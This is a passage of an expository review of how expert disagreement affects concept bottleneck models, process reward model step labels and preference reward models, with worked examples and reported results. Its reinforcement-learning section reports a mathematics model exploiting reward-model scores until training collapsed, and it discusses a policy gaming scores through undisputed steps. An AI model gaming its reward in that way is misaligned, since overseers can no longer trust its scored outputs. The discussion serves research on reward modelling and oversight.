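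On CUB, the latent class model reaches a species accuracy of 72.4%, compared with 69.9% for the better stochastic model and 67.5% for the ordinary model. Its largest gain is in predicting the whole list of 112 concepts at once. The published scores imply that it gives the recorded list a typical probability of about 30%, compared with less than one in ten million for the ordinary model. Such a high probability is possible because the species-level labels contain at most 200 different lists. The model has therefore probably learned how concepts go together partly by learning which species exist.

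*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) presents a method meant to separate the model's own uncertainty from disagreement among people. Five versions of the concept predictor each give a probability, and the lowest and highest form an interval. A wide interval suggests that the model needs more training data. A separate output predicts how much annotators disagree, and a high value is a reason to send the case to a person. If the interval is wide and the predicted disagreement is high, the system gives no answer.

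In a dataset of restaurant reviews, "disagreement" means the share of annotators who answered "unknown", for example because a review doesn't mention the noise level. The new model's predictions of disagreement had a correlation of 0.785 with the annotators' labels, compared with 0.356 for the best alternative. But the alternatives had not learned from the "unknown" answers, and the new model also scored 0.356 without its dedicated output. On toxic posts and emotions, the best correlations were 0.463 and 0.198. The method is thus better at recognising that a text lacks information than at predicting when people will read it differently.

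Mukherjee and colleagues also report that correcting the concepts with the highest predicted disagreement raised accuracy on the reviews by 18.7 points, compared with 6.4 points for correcting the concepts the model was least sure about. This result is hard to interpret because they describe correcting the top five concepts, but the dataset has only four, so both strategies should have corrected all of them.

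Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that methods using labels from language models usually ignore how unreliable those labels can be. They propose measuring this uncertainty and using it in training.

The stochastic, latent class and interval-based models still treat one expert's correction as the true value, and they cannot record that a second expert would have entered the opposite value.

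### When two experts enter opposite values

Suppose a model estimates the probability that a lung nodule is cancerous from two concepts, a spiky border and a lobed outline. It computes

score = −1.9 + 3 × spiky + 2 × lobed

and converts the score to a probability with 1 / (1 + e^(−score)). It predicts 0.45 for both concepts, and the hospital orders a biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 60%. Expert A corrects "spiky" to 1 and expert B corrects it to 0.

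| What the model uses | Value for "spiky" | Probability of cancer | Biopsy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own prediction | 0.45 | 59% | No |
| Expert A's correction | 1 | 88% | Yes |
| Expert B's correction | 0 | 27% | No |
| Average of the two corrections | 0.5 | 62% | Yes |
| Average of the two answers | – | 57% | No |

The decision here depends on whether the developer averages the corrections or the answers, so averaging is not neutral. Averaging also hides the conflict, since a doctor who sees only 62% cannot tell that one expert's reading implies 88% and the other's 27%. Models trained on definite labels (0 or 1) tend to handle a value like 0.5 badly.

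If the experts are equally reliable and one has made a mistake, their corrections cancel out. The best estimate is then the model's original 59%, provided its predictions are well calibrated. If the experts define "spiky" differently, neither 59% nor 62% represents either expert's view.

In a model that links concepts, a disputed correction to one concept also changes the model's estimates of related concepts. Suppose there are two equally likely types of nodule. Irregular nodules have a spiky border 80% of the time and a lobed outline 70% of the time, compared with 10% and 20% for smooth nodules. If expert A marks the border as spiky, the probability of a lobed outline rises from 45% to 64%. If expert B marks it as not spiky, that probability falls to 29%, although neither expert said anything about lobes. The model's two final predictions then move further apart, to 92% and 21%. The update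 is right if the correction is true, but it also makes a wrong or disputed correction more influential.

Showing both answers avoids these problems. The doctor would see "88% if the border counts as spiky, 27% if not" and learn that the decision depends on this one judgment. If both answers had been above 60%, the dispute would not have affected the decision and the experts could have left it unresolved.

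Showing both answers becomes harder as more concepts are disputed, since ten disputed yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations. Mukherjee and colleagues' method can instead calculate the lowest and highest possible scores, but that range can be misleading. Suppose expert A sees a spiky border without lobes and expert B sees lobes without spikes. The model gives 75% for A's full reading and 52% for B's, but the range runs from 13% to 96% because it includes a nodule with neither feature and one with both. Running the model once with each expert's full set of values produces only scores based on a reading that an expert gave.

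The remaining option is to defer, which means handing the concept to a person. Pugnana, Massidda and colleagues (2025), in *Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models*, train a model to decide when to do this. Each wrong value costs 1 and each request for help costs a fixed amount, so it should ask when

expert's error rate + cost of asking < model's error rate

If the model is wrong on 30% of similar cases, the expert is wrong on 20%, and deferring carries a penalty of 0.05, the model should defer to the expert. On CUB, deferring concepts brought no advantage in a test with simulated human labels based on the workers' stated certainty, because the simulated labels were not reliable enough.

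The method assumes a single expert and counts every disagreement with the recorded label as an error. If the recorded labels follow A's definition of "spiky", B will appear unreliable and the model will learn not to defer to B. So even when a model can defer to a person, someone still has to decide whose definition the labels should follow.

Deferring works best when another review can resolve the disagreement, for example because one expert had not seen an earlier scan. When A and B understand each other's definitions and still disagree, a third expert would only side with one of them. The doctor would learn more from seeing both answers and why they differ.

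## Process reward models under disputed step labels

When two experts enter opposite values into a concept bottleneck model, a doctor can look at both answers. A process reward model may score many thousands of solutions while another model trains on its scores, so nobody looks at both labels for every disputed step. The scores reflect the rules the annotators followed, or the software that replaced them.

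### How people labelled PRM800K

The best-known human step labels are in PRM800K, the dataset Lightman and colleagues released with their study. It has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 model-written solutions to mathematics problems. Annotators saw the correct final answer, which could help them notice their own misunderstandings, but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method.

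The instructions define a step as neutral if it is correct, reasonable and appropriate in context, and if any computation in it is easy to verify. A step is positive if it also makes progress towards the solution, and negative if it fits neither definition. The paper's main text instead describes "neutral" as a label for ambiguous steps, such as one that is subtly misleading. But the instructions also require a neutral label when an annotator is certain that a step is true but useless. Developers therefore can't treat a neutral label as a sign of doubt or convert it to a soft label of 0.5.

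In the first phase, which produced about 5% of the labels, annotators judged several possible next steps at each point and could write their own if all of them were bad. In the second phase, they worked through a complete solution and stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues chose this stopping rule to make the comparison with outcome supervision fair. If a solution is correct, both kinds of feedback imply that every step is right. If it is wrong, both reveal that there is a mistake, and process supervision adds only its location. Stopping early also kept the labelling effort similar, because when an answer is hard to check, annotators have to judge a solution by looking for its first mistake.

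To qualify, annotators had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on a 30-question test. The researchers had marked which steps an annotator could reasonably call wrong, which allowed some differences of opinion. But an annotator with a consistently different standard would probably have failed, so the labels mostly follow the researchers' idea of a good step.

### Which disputes the rules settle

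Other projects chose different labelling rules. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) train a model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Their labeller, the language model QwQ-32B, marks each step good or bad and keeps labelling after an error, because the searching model can recover with a better query. The table compares their rules with those of PRM800K and the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues.

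| Type of step | PRM800K | Physics solutions | Document search |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, but makes no progress | Neutral | No error | Bad |
| True, but hard to verify or unsupported | Negative | No error | Bad |
| False, but corrected later | Negative | Error | Bad |
| Any step after the first error | No label | No label | Good or bad |

In the second row, PRM800K and the physics study settle a dispute about standards in opposite ways. An expert who rejects unsupported claims would often follow PRM800K's rules but break the physics study's. A reward model trained on both datasets would receive contradictory labels even if no annotator had made a mistake.

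The rules also determine how many correct answers are counted as having faulty reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues classified the errors in the 24 physics solutions that had a correct answer but flawed reasoning. In eight, the error was in an exploratory attempt or the model repaired it. In seven, it concerned a side claim, and in another seven, it was a calculation or algebra slip that did not affect the requested answer. Only two solutions had a serious flaw in the argument for the answer. Counting only such flaws would cut the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 16% to about 1%.

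Written rules leave other disputes open. PRM800K requires computations to be easy to verify, but that rule doesn't cover gaps in an argument that aren't computations. In one solution, the model rewrites an expression and adds the comment that it looks simpler because it is now "a difference of two multiples of t". The comment is true but pointless, and in the next step the model factors the expression incorrectly. Lightman and colleagues call the justification strange, and their reward model accepted it. One expert might consider it harmless, while another might see it as the start of the mistake.

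Exploratory steps raise a similar problem. The physics rules count only false claims in intermediate steps as errors, but PRM800K's labelers judge whether each step is reasonable, and two mathematicians can disagree about whether an unpromising idea was worth trying.

Someone also has to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on a new line, so the model's line breaks set the boundaries. Yeadon and colleagues asked for one logical operation per step, but this did not remove the one-step ambiguity about where an error begins. In *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025), a step is a model's use of a tool such as a calculator or search engine, and annotators separately judge the thought behind it, the choice of tool and the input. Separate judgments can show that two annotators agree about the action but not the reason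 for it.

Labelling schemes also differ in how they treat the steps after a disputed error. In ToolComp, annotators rewrite a wrong step, and the model continues from the corrected version. This gives every later label a clear meaning, but two annotators who disagree at step 2 may then judge different versions of step 3. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (Sun, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a common practice in automatic labelling of marking every step after the first error as wrong. If one expert places the first error at step 2 and another at step 4, the first expert's label makes step 3 wrong, although neither expert found fault with it.

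### How a dispute lowers the score

Suppose a solution has ten steps and the reward model gives each a 0.95 probability of being correct. If the step scores are multiplied together, the solution scores 0.95¹⁰, or 0.60. Now suppose experts are evenly split on steps like the sixth, and the model has learned to give such steps 0.5. The score falls to 0.95⁹ × 0.5, or 0.32. A solution with 22 undisputed steps, each scored 0.95, would score slightly higher.

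The dispute has a different effect when the scores are combined in other ways. Taking the minimum gives 0.95 without the disputed step and 0.5 with it, no matter how many other steps are disputed. Gadetsky and colleagues use the score of the last step, so a dispute at step 6 matters only if it affects that score.

The product of the step scores can also count the same dispute several times. Suppose a solution has two gaps in its justification, and half of the experts reject every such gap while the other half accept them all. If experts label every step, each gap scores 0.5 and their product is 0.25, although half of the experts accept the whole solution. First-error labels avoid this in principle, because strict experts stop at the first gap and only lenient experts label the second. A model that learns this pattern scores the gaps 0.5 and 1, and the product of 0.5 matches the share of experts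 who accept the solution. But an overseer who reads the individual scores would think that nobody objects to the second gap.

### Would training favour steps that nobody disputes?

The arithmetic suggests that a process reward model would rank some flawed solutions above sound ones, but this is an inference, since none of these studies trained a model on steps that qualified experts had disputed. Suppose one solution takes a sound shortcut that half of the experts reject as unjustified, and scores 0.32. Another contains a false step that experts usually overlook, so its ten steps each score 0.95, which multiply to 0.60. The reward model ranks the second solution higher because it has learned to predict which steps annotators accept, and annotators are sometimes wrong.

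A model that trains on these scores could learn to avoid whatever divides annotators. This would sometimes help oversight. If the model replaced the shortcut with four smaller steps that everyone accepts, the score would rise from 0.32 to 0.95¹³, or 0.51, and people would find the argument easier to check. But the model could also raise its score by choosing a familiar method over a better one. Checking the final answer as well would catch false steps that lead to a wrong answer, but not those that leave the answer unchanged.

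One result suggests that disputed step labels may have little effect when a reward model only chooses among finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues scored solutions by the product and by the minimum of the step scores, counting neutral labels first as positive and then as negative. Across the four combinations, the share of problems solved ranged from 77.4% to 78.2%, a difference of four problems out of 500. But the test did not vary how often annotators disagreed. Disputed labels could also matter more in reinforcement learning, where training can change what a model writes to raise its score.

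### Labels from repeated continuations

Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them from final answers. A language model continues the solution from a given step many times, and the step's score is the share of these continuations, or rollouts, that reach the correct answer. This method requires a known answer but no expert to label the steps.

Sun and colleagues point out that a false step can pass this test if the model later corrects the error. Many earlier methods label a step correct if even one continuation succeeds. Their method, EpicPRM, divides the success rate after the step by the rate from the start of the problem, and labels the step correct if the ratio is above 0.5. It also accounts for how probable each continuation was, which the example below leaves out.

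| | False step in an easy problem | Sound step in a hard problem |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate from the start | 90% | 20% |
| Success rate after the step | 60% | 30% |
| Label if any of 16 continuations succeeds | Correct | Correct |
| Label if at least half must succeed | Correct | Wrong |
| Label if the ratio must exceed 0.5 | Correct | Correct |

The ratio rule correctly accepts the sound step in the hard problem, but all three rules accept the false step in the easy one. The ratio rule would reject that step only if the success rate fell to 45% or less. A more capable model would repair the error more often, so whether the false step counts as correct could depend on which model is used.

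Sun and colleagues applied their method to 1,000 human-labelled steps from PRM800K and found that some steps people had marked wrong still led to correct answers. Even so, for two of the three models tested, a reward model trained on 50,000 of their automatic rollout labels chose correct answers slightly more often than one trained on PRM800K. For the smallest model, accuracy was 38.0% compared with 35.8%. Rollout labels can therefore help select answers even when they don't match human judgments of the steps.

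An expert's "false" label and a rollout's "correct" label for the same step can both be right, because the expert judges the step itself while the rollout measures whether the solution can still reach the answer. An overseer who wants to know whether the reasoning is sound therefore can't use a high rollout success rate to settle a dispute between two experts.

### Reward models without human labels

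Gadetsky and colleagues train a reward model without step labels or correct answers. To score the guess that a solution first goes wrong at step 4, their method writes a plus sign after each of the first three steps and a minus sign after the fourth, then adds up the log probabilities that a language model assigns to those signs. They train the reward model to make guesses with high scores.

The method scores several solutions together, so that earlier ones serve as examples for later ones. Scoring them together improved the results, but it could make the total misleadingly high when every solution had its error in the same position, so the researchers added a correction.

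On ProcessBench, a benchmark with human first-error labels, the resulting reward model scored between 39.8 and 58.3 on four sets of problems. The score balances finding the first error against recognising sound solutions. The same language model scored between 26.6 and 49.8 when it judged each solution separately. When choosing the best of eight answers, the unsupervised reward model was as accurate as one trained in the same way on PRM800K's human labels (60.1% and 60.0%). Gadetsky and colleagues acknowledge that it may be worse than the best supervised models at locating errors, but argue that a reward model can be useful without locating them perfectly.

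The unsupervised reward model was also more robust in reinforcement learning. Training a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with the reward model based on human labels collapsed in fewer than 50 rounds, as the mathematics model learned to exploit the scores. Training it with the unsupervised reward model finished with no sign of exploitation, although a general-purpose model of similar size eventually exploited both reward models. The researchers don't fully know why the unsupervised scores were more robust, so the result is weak evidence about the quality of human labels.

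Step labeling still requires a standard when a language model replaces the annotators. The model has some tendency to accept or reject a gap in an argument, but nobody chose that tendency or wrote it down. Unlike with human labels, an expert who disagrees has no annotator to ask what rule was applied.

### Selecting labels by agreement

One method between using human labels and using none is to combine several cheap labellers and train on a selection of their labels. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, March 2026) applies this method to biology questions, such as whether suppressing one gene in a type of cell affects the activity of another. The dataset had 351,000 model-written answers with reasoning, far too many for biologists to label step by step.

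Six automatic labellers judged each step. Three were the same language model with different prompts, and the other three were smaller models that continued the reasoning and checked whether it reached the correct answer. A majority vote set the label. Chan and colleagues then calculated two measures of how far to trust it:

1. **Agreement on the step** is 1 minus the variance of the six votes, coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 when the vote is unanimous, 0.86 when it is five to one and 0.75 when it is evenly split.
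2. **Agreement in the neighbourhood** is the average of the first measure over the 20 most similar steps. Similarity depends on the wording, and some versions also require the steps to concern similar genes.

Suppose the labellers split three to three on a step, but were unanimous on 15 of its 20 neighbours and evenly split on the other five. The step's own agreement is 0.75 and its neighbourhood's is 0.94. The neighbourhood measure does not depend on which label the labellers agreed on, so it would be just as high if they had called some neighbours correct and others wrong. The paper's theoretical guarantee assumes that similar steps share the same true label.

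A threshold on each measure divides the steps into four groups. The original data contained many easy steps on which everyone agreed, so the researchers choose whole solutions such that each group supplies close to a quarter of the steps. This can increase the share of disputed steps. They can also leave out a particular group's labels when calculating the training loss, including the labels of disputed steps.

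The researchers tested the reward models by having them choose the best of eight answers. Where the last column has two figures, they come from two ways of measuring similarity between genes.

| Test | All 351,000 solutions | Selected 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| New cell type, answers from Qwen3-4B (F1) | 64.0% | About 64.5% |
| New cell type, answers from RBIO1, a biology model (F1) | 70.6% | 68.4% and 69.7% |
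| Gene variants and disease (accuracy) | 83.4% | 84.5% and 84.1% |

Selection greatly reduced the amount of data used with little loss in performance, but there is little evidence that it improves the reward model. It gained half a point in the first test and lost one or two points in the second. The percentages in the third test are consistent with a set of 290 questions. If that was its size, selection led to two or three more correct answers.

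Training only on steps with high agreement on both measures gave an F1 of about 64% with 62% of the labels. Adding steps that divided the labellers but whose neighbours had agreed-on labels improved results on the new cell type. Even steps with low agreement on both measures sometimes helped, perhaps because some were difficult rather than mislabelled. Dropping every disputed step would therefore have discarded useful training data.

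But shared errors can make a wrong label look reliable, as in the Dawid-Skene model. Half of the votes came from one language model, which can repeat the same mistake under all three prompts. All six labellers used the correct final answer, so they could agree that a step was good just because the solution reached that answer. Chan and colleagues measured success by final answers and had no expert step labels for comparison.

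If the labellers were experts with different standards, training only on the steps they agreed on would leave out the cases where those standards differ. The reward model would still have to score such steps later, without having been trained on any expert's judgement of them.

### Auditors agree on answers more than on reasoning

Kim and colleagues checked their automatic labels by having a second model, Claude Opus 4.7, apply the same rules to 500 steps. One label was invalid, leaving 499.

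| Type of step | Steps | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 200 | 91.0% | 0.82 |
| Search | 249 | 77.1% | 0.52 |
| Reasoning without a search or answer | 50 | 56.0% | 0.12 |

The last kappa is based on only 50 reasoning steps and has a standard error of about 0.14, so the two models may have agreed no more often than chance. Kim and colleagues attribute the low agreement to how subjective it is to decide whether a thought adds useful new information. The labelling prompt also included the correct answer, so a labeller could judge a final answer largely by comparing the two, but had no such help with a thought.

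Neither the overall kappa of 0.61 nor a separate human check shows this difference. The research team labelled 50 complete solutions and agreed with QwQ-32B on 84% of the steps. At the dataset's average length, 50 solutions contain about 175 steps. Only 0.5% of all steps were separate reasoning steps, so the expected number in this sample is about one. The check therefore supports the labels for searches and answers but provides almost no evidence about the labels for reasoning.

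Kim and colleagues built training pairs of preferred and rejected steps from the reward model's scores and the quality of the eventual answers. Reasoning steps made up 0.4% of the preferred steps and 4.2% of the rejected ones. This is consistent with training discouraging the steps that labellers find hardest to judge, but the reasoning steps may also have been less useful than a search.

After training on these pairs, 26.8% of correct answers had at least one apparently flawed earlier step, compared with 40.3% after training on pairs chosen by final answers alone. The number of correct answers also rose, from 447 to 474 out of 1,500. But QwQ-32B supplied both the training labels and the judgments in this test, so part of the improvement may reflect its particular standard. A human evaluation with separate figures for reasoning steps would be more convincing.

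### When the labeller knows the answer

PRM800K's annotators, QwQ-32B and all six labellers in the biology study had access to the correct answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested how having the answer affects language models that check reasoning. They asked eight models to find the first error in each of the 237 physics solutions, with and without the correct answer.

On average, the answer raised balanced accuracy, the mean of the detection rates for flawed and sound solutions, from 0.637 to 0.796. The improvement came mainly from solutions with a wrong answer, where the models detected errors 30 percentage points more often. On solutions that reached the right answer despite an error, detection fell by 8 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3. A program that flagged every solution with a wrong answer, without checking the reasoning, would have scored 0.888, better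 than the models' average.

The researchers then kept the reasoning the same and changed only the answer they presented as correct. For 82 solutions with a wrong answer, they told seven of the models that this wrong answer was right. The share of solutions the models flagged was about 66 percentage points lower than when they received the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they received no answer.

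Seeing a wrong answer presented as correct led the models to accept errors they had already found and to flag sound solutions. In 177 cases, a model working without the answer had identified the exact first error. When the model was then shown the wrong answer as correct, it accepted the solution in 55% of these cases, compared with 1% when it was shown the true answer. When the researchers supplied a wrong answer for 50 sound solutions, the share flagged rose by 58 percentage points, and 83% of the new flags were on a step in the middle of the argument.

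Relying on a trusted answer is partly reasonable, because every solution with a wrong answer contained an error, compared with 16% of those with a correct answer. The true answer is therefore strong evidence of whether a solution contains an error, but it doesn't locate the error. With the true answer, models named the exact step more often (38% of flawed solutions compared with 26%), but they also placed the error too late more often (35% compared with 21%). Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked backwards from the conclusion.

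The experiment raises a similar concern about people but doesn't test it, since no human annotators took part. In the second phase of PRM800K, only 13.2% of the solutions reached the correct answer. Annotators could check each solution's answer against the correct one, so they usually knew there was a mistake before they began looking for it. This may have made them search more carefully or blame a sound but unusual step. When the solution's answer was correct, they may have been more forgiving. Two annotators who both know the correct answer might also agree more often for reasons unrelated to the step, which would make their labels look more reliable than they are.

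The 66-point fall is not an estimate of any such effect, because it comes from false answers and annotators usually receive true ones. But false answers are not rare. Yeadon and colleagues judged the official answer wrong or physically flawed in 16 of the 99 questions they reviewed closely. If a model's solution ends with the same wrong answer, an annotator would be in much the same position as the models in the experiment.

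Researchers could measure how seeing the answer affects people by randomly giving it to half of a group of physicists. An easier safeguard is to have every annotator record a label before seeing the answer and decide afterward whether to change it. When Yeadon and colleagues did this with the models, seeing the true answer led the models to withdraw some correct flags. On solutions with a right answer and a real error, they withdrew flags 19 points more often than when only asked to reconsider. If annotators' first labels stay in the dataset, an overseer can still find objections that annotators dropped after seeing the answer.

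## Reward models trained on split preferences

A preference reward model is trained only on which of two whole responses people chose, so it lacks the information a process reward model gets about which step an expert rejected.

Most preference reward models use the Bradley-Terry model to connect choices with scores. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, the probability that a person chooses A is

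P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B. A Bradley-Terry reward model fits this pair best when it predicts a 0.6 probability that A is preferred, which makes the gap between the two scores ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator finds the responses nearly equal and would pick A six times in ten, or six in ten firmly prefer A and the rest firmly prefer B. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that the Bradley-Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking this gap.

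A small reward gap can still have a large effect. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model. At the optimum, training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^(gap/β). If β is 0.1 and the model began by writing both equally often, it ends up writing A 98% of the time. That does little harm if the annotators were nearly indifferent, but if they had firm views, four in ten would almost always get the response they reject.

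### Borda count and average value

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but isn't given to the reward model, such as who the annotator is or which criterion they applied. The paper proves that when hidden context is present, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of votes it wins against the others. The proof assumes that there is plenty of data and that all pairs are compared equally often.

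The example below adapts one of theirs to ten doctors comparing three chatbot responses. The doctor who values B at 1 is one of the four who value A at 0.

| Response | Value to the doctors | Average value | Average share of votes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 for six, 0 for four | 6.0 | 60% |
| B | 3 for nine, 1 for one | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 for all ten | 2.0 | 25% |

Response A has the highest average value and beats both B and C by six votes to four. But B beats C by nine votes to one, which gives B the highest Borda count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry model to these votes gives B a score about 0.15 higher than A's and predicts that 54% of doctors would choose B over A, when only 40% do.

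Whether B is the wrong winner depends on how much the strength of a preference should count. Borda count ignores it. Averaging includes it but assumes that a 10 means the same to every doctor. But the psychiatrists in Jafari's study used the same scale very differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

Comparisons alone can't reveal the average value annotators place on each option. Suppose half of the annotators value B 3 points above A and the other half value it 1 point below, so B is better by 1 point on average. In another group, half value B 1 point above A and half value it 3 points below, so B is worse by 1 point on average. Both groups split evenly between A and B, so no training method could tell the groups apart using only their choices.

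The two rankings agree when annotators' values vary around the average in the same random way for every response. Slips can come close to this, but differences in standards usually don't, because they affect some responses much more than others. Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. In the example, two of the six doctors who favour A could move it into first place by pretending to prefer C to B.

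With only two responses to a prompt, Borda count is the same as majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The reward model therefore gives that information a low score, even though it matters a great deal to the minority who need it.

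### Predicting a spread of values

Distributional preference learning replaces the single score with a distribution of values for each response. One version predicts an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and computes

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts a distance in standard deviations into a probability, using the normal curve. Another version gives a probability to each of several evenly spaced values.

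Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a dataset in which some labels mark the more helpful response and others mark the less harmful one. They measured how much of the variation in predicted value the text could explain. For the mean-and-variance version, this was 89% with helpfulness labels alone, 77% with harmlessness labels alone and 53% with the two combined. The drop revealed that the data mixed two standards, although the model was not given the standard behind each label. The test was favourable to the method because the researchers had used GPT-3.5 to relabel half of the data by the opposite standard.

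The size of the predicted spread is hard to interpret, however, because Fang and colleagues show that doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. To fix the scale, they add two coarse labels for each response, such as whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. If "acceptable" is set at 0 on the value scale and "good" at 1, a response that 84% of people would call acceptable and 50% would call good has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A response that 69% would call acceptable and 50% would call good also has an average of 1, but its standard deviation is 2, so it is more divisive.

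Fang and colleagues proved that two such labels are enough to determine both numbers, provided the values are normally distributed. In their experiments, though, the coarse labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, so a spread learned partly from those labels may not match the spread among people.

A normal curve also has only one peak. If half of the experts give a response 1 out of 5 and half give it 5, the average is 3 and the standard deviation is 2. A normal curve with these values peaks at 3 and puts about 20% of experts between 2.5 and 3.5, where there are none. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by training a network to turn random noise into plausible scores. Drawing many scores for one response can reveal two separate groups. Compared with repeated human ratings, the predicted distributions had more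 distinct peaks where people disagreed more.

### How often preferences split

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied two datasets that had kept each annotator's choice. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them saw a tie or only a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each response had at least one annotator who strongly preferred it.

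The table gives the main causes they found in samples of diverging pairs. A pair can have more than one cause.

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Request with more than one reasonable interpretation | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
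| Differences between two refusals | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most of the disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. But they inferred the causes by reading the responses, and they agreed with each other only moderately on the full set of causes (kappa 0.59 and 0.58). They could easily mistake an annotator who overlooked an error in a long response for one who likes long responses.

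Standard reward models scored responses almost as far apart when annotators' preferences split as when they agreed. For one model, trained to predict HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 ratings, the average gap between the two responses' scores was 1.57 points when annotators agreed on the better response, 1.34 when they strongly preferred opposite responses, and 0.86 when most of them saw a tie.

The researchers then trained a mean-and-variance model on all the annotators' labels, including whether each preference was strong, slight or absent. They used it to detect splits by finding pairs with similar averages and wide spreads. On MultiPref, its AUROC for this task was 0.615, compared with 0.458 for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels. The two models were equally good at predicting which response people preferred. An earlier mean-and-variance method, which learned only from which response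 won, reached 0.549 and was much worse at predicting the winner, so the strength of each preference seems to be useful.

The improvement of 0.16 overstates how well the new model works, because guessing scores 0.5 and the Bradley-Terry model scored below that. Nemotron, a larger existing reward model, scored 0.400 when small gaps between rewards were treated as signs of disagreement. Treating large gaps as the sign instead would give 0.600, almost as good as the new model, perhaps because responses that strongly divide people also tend to differ greatly. On HelpSteer2, the mean-and-variance model reached 0.582, while a model that predicted the probability of each rating from 1 to 5 reached 0.648.

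Annotators who disagree about which response is best may still find the losing response acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked Malaysian participants to judge whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, across 107 prompts. On 79% of the prompts, two or more responses were each accepted by at least two of the three participants. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards these valid alternatives.

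The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it appears. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have met the same condition. But the method of collecting judgments is useful, because a forced choice can't distinguish two doctors who would accept either response from two who each consider the other's choice unsafe.

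### The case for removing conflicting pairs

Keeping every label doesn't help a model that has no way to represent disagreement. When Zhang and colleagues trained the Bradley-Terry model on all the MultiPref labels instead of the majority label, its accuracy fell from 66.3% to 64.8% and it got no better at detecting split preferences.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give another reason to remove conflicts. In early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences tended to teach reward models spurious cues such as text format. When two similar pairs of responses carry opposite labels, their content can't explain both, so the model may fit the labels through an incidental difference, such as which response used bullet points. Liu and colleagues describe this observation as under-studied and mention it only in an appendix.

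The researchers collected 40 million pairs and kept 26 million. Language models first rated how objective and how controversial each pair was. Human annotators prioritized objective pairs with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't decide. A later automatic stage kept a pair only if its label matched the prediction of a reward model trained on human-checked labels and passed a second check by other models. The researchers also reversed the labels of many rejected pairs and found that training on them improved results further.

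In tests on an early version of the data, adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial reward model. But an 8-billion-parameter model trained on only about 290,000 curated pairs outperformed the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

These results are strong evidence for checking labels, but they don't isolate the effect of removing real conflicts. In one comparison, the initial model averaged 71.0 on the benchmarks. Human curation raised this to 72.1 when annotators had a description of what a good response required, and to 74.2 when they could also use search engines and AI tools. Those tools mainly help annotators correct mistakes and supply missing facts.

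The benchmarks may also favour this approach. Liu and colleagues note that the test pairs they reviewed had clear winners, so high scores are weak evidence of how a model treats contested responses. They also acknowledge that their annotation rules may miss minority preferences. Reversing labels carries the same risk as GLAD's negative abilities, because the original annotator may have applied a different standard.

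### Labels with no preference behind them

Both approaches assume that a recorded preference reflects the annotator's opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is often untrue. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions even when they have no opinion. In one chatbot dataset, one annotator rated the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

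Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone had rated the same exchange twice and the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the rater had no real preference in 57% of these cases, and in 32% had formed one on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced one day and evasive the next. These percentages cover only conflicting ratings, so they don't measure how many ratings in the whole dataset reflect no real preference.

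The researchers recommend excluding or downweighting answers that don't reflect a preference, and asking better questions when people form a view on the spot. They would use methods that preserve disagreement only for stable preferences. They also warn that consistency checks can't detect annotators who interpret a criterion differently from others but apply it consistently, as the strict psychiatrist seems to have done.

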